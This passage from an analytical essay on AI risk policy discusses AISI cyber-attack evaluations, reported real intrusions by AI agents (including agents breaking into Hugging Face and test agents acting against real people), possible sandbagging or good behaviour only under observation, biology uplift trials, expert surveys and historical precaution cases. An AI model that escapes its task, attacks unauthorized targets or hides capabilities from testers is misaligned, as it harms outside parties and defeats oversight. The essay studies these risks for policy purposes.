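Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would have beaten the older by at least this much about 18% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is further evidence of a real improvement, because the older version could not complete that network.

Both networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which has software that detects attacks automatically and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*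 gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs imply with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network.

The models might be much less successful at attacking a real network. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and nobody was defending the test network during the attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that a setup mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation.

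Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

### Did the cyber tests give useful warning?

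The table lists AISI's tests alongside real intrusions. The August intrusion is the least certain entry. It comes from *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber security.

| Date | AISI's tests | Real intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 8 months | Anthropic reports a spying campaign that AI carried out almost entirely |
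| February 2026 | AISI shortens its estimate to 4.7 months | |
| April 2026 | A model finishes The Last Ones | Earliest of the break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests, undisclosed until July |
| May 2026 | A model finishes Cooling Tower | |
| July 2026 | | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | AISI reports that agents in one of its own tests acted against real people | Suspected Chinese actors reportedly use autonomous AI against government bodies in an Asian country |
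| December 2026 | Two models solve Zero Energy | |

Tests on simulated networks did not predict the spying campaign, which became public five months before any model had finished one. One reason is that the models work alone in these tests, whereas the spies stepped in at critical decision points. A model that gets stuck halfway through The Last Ones could still be very useful to a skilled hacker who can take over from there. AISI also did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker.

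There was better warning of the Hugging Face breach. Three months earlier, AISI had shown that a model could attack a whole network without help. But AISI had told that model to attack and given it access to the network, so the test couldn't show that agents would leave a test environment and break into a company nobody had asked them to attack.

AISI correctly estimated that AI models would complete longer tasks over time, but it underestimated how fast. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and tracks the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. One estimate had this length doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8 times a year, and another had it doubling every 4.7 months, or growing 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer tell how far above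 the trends they were.

I think these tests were useful to anyone who followed them. A company can patch its systems and restrict access in three months, but few legislatures can pass a law that quickly. The Zero Energy result may be a warning of attacks on better-defended networks, but it's too early to know how far off those attacks would be.

### What a test can miss

Success on a test shows that a model has an ability, at least under the test's conditions, but a model that fails might still succeed with more time, better software around it or a more skilful user. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) on its first two networks. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and an attacker with more money could continue past it.

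A model with the situational awareness described earlier may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then hide a dangerous skill by failing on purpose, or behave well only while someone is watching. This possibility casts more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones. It could in principle explain another model's failure at Zero Energy, but not the two Astra models' success.

Developers often run their own tests, and can then choose the tasks, the budget and which results to publish. Outside testers reduce this problem but still depend on the developers, since only the company that hosts a model can switch off its safeguards for a test. Some will also depend on developers for money. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.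 Part of its job is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The companies' funding doesn't show that the lab's findings will be biased, but the lab would be more independent if it didn't need their money.

Finally, researchers test what is easy to test. Hacking happens on computers, so a simulated network can closely resemble a real one. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, but most tests of whether AI could help consist of written questions.

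### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures how much AI improves people's success at a task. Researchers randomly choose which participants get access to AI, so the groups with and without access should otherwise differ only by chance.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that experts had also attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

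Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

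Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI hindered people, and too few succeeded in either group to show that it was useless.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

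The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

For the three core tasks together, the same model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 novices, 66 would complete the core tasks with only the internet. With AI, the estimate is 87, with an interval from 46 to 155. AI might therefore have reduced the number who succeeded or more than doubled it.

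If the trial's statistical model is sound, AI in mid-2025 probably did not improve novices' laboratory work by anything close to the factor of four that Zhang found for tasks on computers. But there were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

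Even a precise result would have left important questions open. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. On the other hand, they tested only novices, and AI may help people more if they already have laboratory skills and can recognise bad advice.

A reanalysis of the trial suggests that newer models would help more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the correct materials, and only 12 of them finished the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been 41%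 (12 out of 29), not 21% (12 out of 56).

Much of the failure, then, came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is good evidence that the trial's result is out of date, but we can't predict from it what a new trial would find. The 29 people who made the right choices may have been better than average at laboratory work, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for everyone else.

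Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. METR (2026), a post by one of the people who ran the 2025 trial, explains why such trials are rare. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests are still a good guide. It also warns that trials with teams of experts, which are essential for studying the worst kinds of misuse, would be much harder to design.

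### Near misses

Near misses can provide evidence about a harm long before it happens, because they are usually much more common. In an invented example, an AI agent goes beyond its task in 1 of every 100 runs, gets out of its test environment in a tenth of those cases, and seriously harms someone outside in a tenth of those escapes. It therefore causes serious harm once in 10,000 runs, and there is about a 90% chance that the first 1,000 runs include no such harm. In those 1,000 runs, however, the agent will go beyond its task about ten times and escape about once. A record of these near misses is enough to estimate how often the agent goes beyond its task and gives weak evidence about how often it then escapes, while a record of harms alone would usually be empty.

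She still has to guess how often an escape ends in serious harm. She could test the remaining safeguard separately, but if she tests it on ordinary agents, she may overestimate how well it would stop one that has got past the other safeguards.

The same event can be an incident for a small harm and a near miss for a larger one. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Any harm those people suffered is a realised harm, but the event is also evidence of what a more capable agent might do with the same access. The Hugging Face breach is also a near miss in this sense.

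A near miss can also show which precautions are sensible, even without data on how often agents misbehave. After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work around the start of October: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs them.

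Counts of near misses are harder to interpret because, like counts of harm, they depend on how closely people look. Also, once somebody fixes the weakness behind a near miss, the old rate no longer applies.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss, as NASA's managers did with the eroded O-rings. The State Department processed none of the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted. Someone could make the same mistake by finding that outcome reassuring about the model rather than about the department's checks.

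### Asking experts

For some risks, researchers can test little and have no past cases to count, so they ask experts. The Delphi method is meant to improve on an ordinary survey. Experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, read each other's answers, and can then revise their own. Nobody has to defer to a famous colleague, because the answers are anonymous, and experts who misunderstood a question can correct themselves.

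In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and then for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

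Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power.

The next table covers the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column shows incident shares from Rao and colleagues' comparison, which sorted incidents into the same risk categories. Where they gave a share only for a broader category, the table gives an upper limit.

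| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | At most about 0.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.9% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | 11% | At most 3.6% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | At most 3.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | At most 12.9% |

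Of the five risks that experts rated most severe, only false information may be common in the record. Fraud, which made up 14.7% of recorded incidents, isn't among the five. Much of this difference is expected, because the experts rated severity and the record counts frequency. The same experts also ranked risks differently when asked a different question. When they chose the three risks that worried them most, excessive reliance on AI came 8th out of 24, but only 20th on severity.

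### What counted as a catastrophe?

Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe broadly, so a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years does not refer only to mass death. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

The financial threshold of $100 billion is much easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. If an expert added up losses over the five years, an average of $20 billion a year would be enough. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Treating the two thresholds as equal values a life at $100,000, far less than rich countries normally do when they assess safety rules.

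The averages don't show which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind. An expert who gave environmental harm a 12% chance may have been thinking of costs, not deaths. By comparison, forecasters in earlier tournaments gave chances between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues point out that one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths.

Combining the 18 estimates would also be wrong, because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could belong to both of the top two. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate that chance, and they warn readers against inferring it.

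Averages can also hide disagreement. If 80 experts out of 100 put a risk at 2% and the other 20 put it at 52%, the average is 12%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

I also doubt the lowest figures. Even with pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks. People dividing 100 points among five boxes may be reluctant to put zero or one in any of them, which would raise the estimates for unlikely catastrophes.

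### How far can the experts be trusted?

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part in their survey. Of the 826 experts they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed it, and others volunteered through a public form. Specialists may also overrate the risks in their own field, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The "pragmatic mitigations" were defined so loosely that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

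The study also leaves out how much each risk could be reduced and at what cost, so it can't show where money would do the most good. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, as saying, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen." Slattery presented the results as a guide to what deserves attention, which is more reasonable than treating 12% as a measured probability.

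Nobody can check these estimates until 2030, but the laboratory trial gave a rare chance to check some others. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's result. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

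| Median prediction of success at the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst predictions. The groups were small and there was only one trial, so that could partly be chance. But it's a reason to doubt that knowing a subject makes someone good at estimating probabilities in it, and Saeri and colleagues chose their experts for knowledge rather than forecasting skill.

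Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's result, and their estimates moved closer together. They said they would put the chance at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. Nobody can check that figure yet either, but by stating in advance what would change their minds, the forecasters made an alarming result harder to explain away later.

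## What happened when governments waited for proof of earlier hazards?

Governments faced the evidence dilemma long before AI. For some older hazards, people now know whether the early warnings were right, so they can compare the harm caused by waiting with the harm caused by acting too soon.

### Tobacco

In 1950, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male hospital patients who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others, so the odds of lung cancer were about 14 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers. An American study that year reached a similar conclusion, and by 1953 researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar.

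In January 1954, American cigarette companies took out advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, denying there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. The US Surgeon General did not conclude that smoking caused lung cancer in men until 1964. Congress then required a mild warning on packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 1971. The Food and Drug Administration gained the power to regulate cigarettes in 2009, 59 years after Doll and Hill's study.

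Some people still asked for more evidence after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence."

The evidence that smoking was dangerous was already strong ten years before tobacco control began in the United States, and the delay probably led to many early deaths. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented about 8 million early deaths in the country since 1964. Much of that benefit came from people who quit after hearing about the danger. The estimate doesn't show how many more lives earlier action would have saved.

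By 1950, smoking had already given thousands of people lung cancer. Tobacco is therefore an example of governments neglecting evidence of past harm, and it is little help in deciding how they should treat a harm that has never happened.

### The ozone layer

Ozone depletion is a better example of an unrecorded risk. In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs hardly break down near the ground, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

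The table draws on *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline on a university website, and on the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993).

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1975 | Theory and laboratory chemistry | Oregon becomes the first state to ban CFCs in sprays |
| July 1975 | The same | A federal safety commission turns down a request to act, citing insufficient evidence |
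| September 1976 | The National Academy of Sciences supports the theory | The academy advises the government to postpone regulation |
| March 1978 | Still no measured loss | US agencies ban CFCs as the propellant in most sprays |
| 1985 | British scientists report a large seasonal loss over Antarctica, the "ozone hole" | |
| September 1987 | Scientists still disagree about the cause of the hole | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol and agree to halve production of certain CFCs by 1998 |

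The spray ban was an easy first step. Sprays accounted for over half of American CFC use, and the ban removed nearly half of total consumption, according to the Federal Register (1993). Companies could switch to other gases or hand pumps, and many did so early. In *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), the Environmental Protection Agency reported that CFC emissions from sprays had already fallen by about 40% between 1973 and 1977.

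Refrigerators and foam were harder to change, and governments waited nearly ten more years before agreeing to limit CFCs in those uses. During that time, the National Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. A government waiting for better evidence would have felt reassured a year before scientists reported the ozone hole. The models did not predict the hole because they left out the reactions on the surface of icy clouds that it depends on. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger, but nobody had predicted where the worst damage would appear or how quickly.

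The delay did lasting damage. Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* reports that October ozone levels at one Antarctic station in the 1990s were less than half their earlier levels. But the Montreal Protocol came early enough to prevent most of the harm to people. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Joe Farman, one of the scientists who discovered the hole, gave politicians little credit, attributing the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

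### The swine flu vaccine

In early 1976, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that experts then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. In March, officials knew that one soldier had died, 13 had fallen ill, and as many as 500 had caught the virus, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

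Experts had reasons to expect a pandemic. The virus differed from the flu then in circulation, so people had little immunity, and the last two changes of this kind had both led to pandemics. Some experts also believed, on thin evidence, that pandemics occurred roughly every 11 years, and the last had been in 1968.

On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a $135 million plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. He said he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution". Figures in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* suggest the gamble was reasonable. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could halve the cost of a similar pandemic, the plan would be worth $135 million as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 7%, ignoring inflation and side effects.

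The vaccine's side effects turned out to be serious. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme in December. By then, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and six of those patients had died. The syndrome occurred in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At that rate, 200 to 400 of the 40 million would develop it. The government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

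The pandemic never came, and public health officials lost credibility, according to an interview with Fineberg in *Swine flu of 1976* (2009).

Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have separated the decision to make the swine flu vaccine from the decision to use it. Manufacturers had to order eggs within two weeks to grow the vaccine in time, but officials did not have to decide that quickly whether to inject 200 million people. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they suggest that the government could have made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak of a given size before using it. One member of the government's advisory committee had proposed a stockpile. Other officials thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. Leading sceptics later claimed that states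 could have planned and vaccinated within two months, but nobody tested this.

New evidence did little to change the plan. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. But nobody had stated in advance what evidence would justify changing the plan, so as long as a pandemic remained possible, Ford had no clear reason to stop.

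Hansen and Tickner argue that, even with hindsight, it isn't obvious that Ford overreacted. Their argument is a fair defence of making the vaccine, but a weaker one of injecting tens of millions of people when no second outbreak had appeared, especially since most experts had thought all along that a pandemic was less likely than not.

### How companies used doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how industries delayed rules on tobacco, acid rain, CFCs and greenhouse gases. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Tobacco companies paid respected scientists to study possible causes of cancer other than smoking. The companies then cited the remaining disagreements as a sign that the question was open, pressed journalists to report both sides, and urged governments to wait.

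Because scientists always have more to find out, a company can delay regulation without proving that its product is safe. It only has to persuade legislators that one more study is necessary. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay" (Hiscott, 2025, *Smokescreen*).

Green knew the tobacco industry from the inside, but he overstated his point by saying "always." The National Academy of Sciences had no commercial interest in CFCs when it advised waiting in 1976. The committee member who wanted to stockpile the flu vaccine was right to ask for more evidence before acting.

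Companies also responded differently. In 1975 SC Johnson, a large maker of sprays, stopped using CFCs, although another executive urged it to wait for a study that would settle the science. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had an obvious interest in delay and held out much longer. BBVA OpenMind quotes DuPont's head telling the US Senate in 1988 that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, and DuPont responded by announcing that it would stop making CFCs.

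Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which of three similar-sounding statements came from the debate over AI. The other two come from the 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper arguing that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The doctor who testified in 1965 demanded "reasonably positive evidence", which was a bad argument because such evidence already existed. The same demand would have been good advice to the flu committee in March 1976. To judge a call for more evidence, we need to know how much evidence already exists and what harm waiting would do, and we can't learn either from the wording. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who wants evidence-based AI policy as a single camp.

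A person's conduct is a better sign of good faith. Someone who sincerely wants more evidence should be willing to say what findings would change her mind, and should support the research or disclosure that could produce them. A company that demands proof while withholding its own test results gives people good reason to be suspicious.

### How common are false alarms?

In 2001, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* examined 14 hazards, including asbestos, CFCs and pollution of the Great Lakes. A British factory inspector had reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898. Britain decided to ban the last common type of asbestos a hundred years later, when it was killing about 3,000 people a year there.

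The agency held that the level of proof needed before governments act depends on how bad the harm could be, what alternatives exist, and the consequences of acting needlessly or failing to act on a real hazard. It accepted that too much precaution is expensive and did not conclude that governments should act on every warning. Its twelve lessons include checking a product's claimed benefits and comparing the product with alternatives.

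During a cholera outbreak in 1854, the London doctor John Snow found that nearly all of 83 people who had died in one area had drunk from the same pump, and he asked the authorities to remove its handle. Most experts rejected his theory that dirty water spread cholera, and nobody identified the responsible bacterium in polluted water until 30 years later. But if Snow had been wrong, removing the handle would only have annoyed some residents.

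All 14 hazards in the 2001 volume turned out to be real. The agency had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but found none of the suggestions suitable. Its second volume, published in 2013, had 20 case studies, according to IISD (2013), a news service on sustainable development. Hansen and Tickner's review appeared in that volume and was meant to address the lack of examples of unnecessary precaution.

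They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. To count as genuine, a case had to meet two criteria:

1. A government suspected a risk and took regulatory action to reduce it. Bans and warning labels counted, but further research did not.
2. Later evidence showed with "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

Only four of the 88 cases met both criteria. The numbers in the table come from counting the cases in their list.

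| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so the United States required a warning label in 1977. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind the rat cancers probably doesn't apply to people. The real risks on the list included ozone depletion, global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Somebody had dismissed each of them as a false alarm.

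This is good evidence that critics of regulation often call an alarm false when it isn't, but much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. The 88 cases came mostly from a few books by critics, so they aren't a representative sample of precautionary rules. If we leave out the unsettled cases and count only the 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm.

Hansen and Tickner's criteria also affect how many false alarms they found. They would not count a rule as a false alarm if it targeted a real risk, even if it was far too strict. They excluded the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, although British vaccination rates fell. They admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and one critic, Cox, disputed their analysis in print. They concluded that false alarms are "few and far between"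 compared with ignored warnings, but they didn't count the ignored warnings, which this comparison requires.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before there is proof. German scientists and officials developed it in the 1970s while trying to find out why forests were dying.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty alone is not a sufficient reason to delay protective measures. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations agreement on the environment, applies this to cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". In a stronger version, a 1990 agreement on the North Sea, governments promised to avoid potentially damaging effects of certain persistent, toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". The strongest versions would forbid any activity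 that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction, because both carry risks. In 1976, for example, either vaccinating 200 million people against swine flu or leaving them unvaccinated might have caused serious harm, so a government that followed the strong form consistently could have done neither.

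One reply is that governments usually have options besides imposing a ban or waiting for proof. In the 1970s, American officials considered banning nitrites in cured meat because nitrites can form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. The government instead ordered meat producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing chemicals.

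Another reply is to limit the precautionary principle to catastrophes. If acting could at worst lose money, while waiting could cause enormous and irreversible harm, the two risks no longer cancel out. Sunstein himself accepted the weak form of the principle and proposed special precautions against catastrophe. This approach works well when only acting or only waiting carries a catastrophic risk. It helps less in AI policy if people believe that restrictions could also be disastrous, for example by delaying important medicines or letting a hostile state take the lead.

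The weak form of the precautionary principle avoids Sunstein's objection and rules out one bad argument for delay. But it leaves open the hardest question, which is how likely the harm is, and nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some estimate of that.

### Do these cases apply to AI?

People can support almost any policy by choosing the right historical cases. In an invented example, experts give 100 warnings, 20 of them correct, and governments act on half of the correct warnings and half of the false ones. A historian who studies disasters will find 10 correct warnings that governments ignored, while one who studies unnecessary rules will find 40 that were based on false alarms. Both can describe their cases accurately without learning that one warning in five was correct.

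The 2001 volume has this problem because the agency chose hazards whose effects were already known. It also recruited authors who had taken part in the events, such as Farman on the ozone layer. They knew their subjects well but were unlikely to conclude that they had exaggerated their own warnings.

Tobacco and asbestos had already harmed people when governments failed to act, so these cases support taking recorded harms seriously more than they support worrying about unrecorded ones. The warnings about CFCs and swine flu concerned harms that had not yet happened, or at least not in the feared form. The CFC warning was right and the swine flu warning was wrong, so these two cases are almost no help in estimating how likely a given warning about AI is to be right.

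AI also changes much faster than those earlier hazards did. American agencies banned CFC sprays less than four years after Molina and Rowland's paper. In February 2026, the British testers estimated that the length of cyber task AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held, the length would double more than nine times in a period as long as the one between the paper and the ban. Waiting is therefore riskier, but a rule based on this year's models may also be out of date sooner.

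AI has many more uses than CFCs did, and some of its benefits would be hard to replace. People could switch from CFC sprays to pumps with little inconvenience. Hansen and Tickner similarly argue that unnecessary caution about food irradiation did little harm because better hygiene could also make food safer. A broad restriction on AI could affect medicine, science and ordinary office work, so acting on a false alarm might do much more harm. This is less of a problem with narrow rules, and even the CFC ban exempted essential uses.

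Hiscott acknowledges another weakness in the comparison with tobacco. Some heads of AI companies publicly warn about the risks of their own products, whereas tobacco executives denied theirs. She mentions a cynical explanation, that these warnings make governments rely on the companies for advice. Even if that is true, a legislator can't assume AI companies will always play risks down.

A government can have good reason to act before anyone has recorded a case of harm. The United States was right to ban CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. But "better safe than sorry" isn't a sufficient reason to act, because precautions can also cause harm. The flu vaccine paralysed some people, and the pandemic it was meant to protect them from never came. The spray ban was also much easier to reverse, since companies could have started using CFCs again, while nobody could remove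 the vaccine from people who had already received it.

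## How can priorities and rules be set while the record is thin?

How much evidence a government needs before it acts depends on how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Before a company sells a drug, it should be very confident that the drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of something toxic. It can be much less confident that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake would matter far less. Statistical methods don't determine how sure the company should be in either case.

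Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report that it has, for example, a 5% probability and let other people decide what to do. That may be good advice for scientists, but it doesn't help a legislator, who has to vote for or against a bill.

### When does a precaution pay?

A precaution is worth its cost if p × L × s > C, where p is the yearly chance of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, s is the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent, and C is the precaution's yearly cost. The yearly chance of the harm must therefore be above C ÷ (L × s) for the precaution to be worth its cost.

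The table compares two precautions against a disaster that would cost $100 billion. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Reporting rule | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $10 million | $5 billion |
| Share of the loss prevented | 1% | 50% |
| Loss prevented if the disaster happens | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Pays above a yearly chance of | 1% | 10% |
| Expected yearly result if the chance is 2% | Gain of $10 million | Loss of $4 billion |
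| Expected yearly result if the chance is 20% | Gain of $190 million | Gain of $5 billion |

Suppose one legislator thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year and another thinks it is 8%. On these figures, both should vote for the reporting rule and against the ban. They only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below each threshold. If the danger later turns out not to exist, the reporting rule will have wasted $10 million a year, compared with $5 billion for the ban.

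The calculation depends heavily on the share of the loss a precaution would prevent, which is usually a guess. If the reporting rule prevented only 0.1% of the loss, its threshold would rise to 10%, the same as the ban's. The formula also treats a loss of $100 billion as a hundred times as bad as a loss of $1 billion, although a country may find it much harder to recover from one enormous loss than from many small ones. It also leaves out how hard the precaution or the harm would be to reverse. A legislator might reasonably demand a higher probability before adopting a precaution that is hard to undo, and a lower one if the harm would be permanent.

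### Rules that produce evidence

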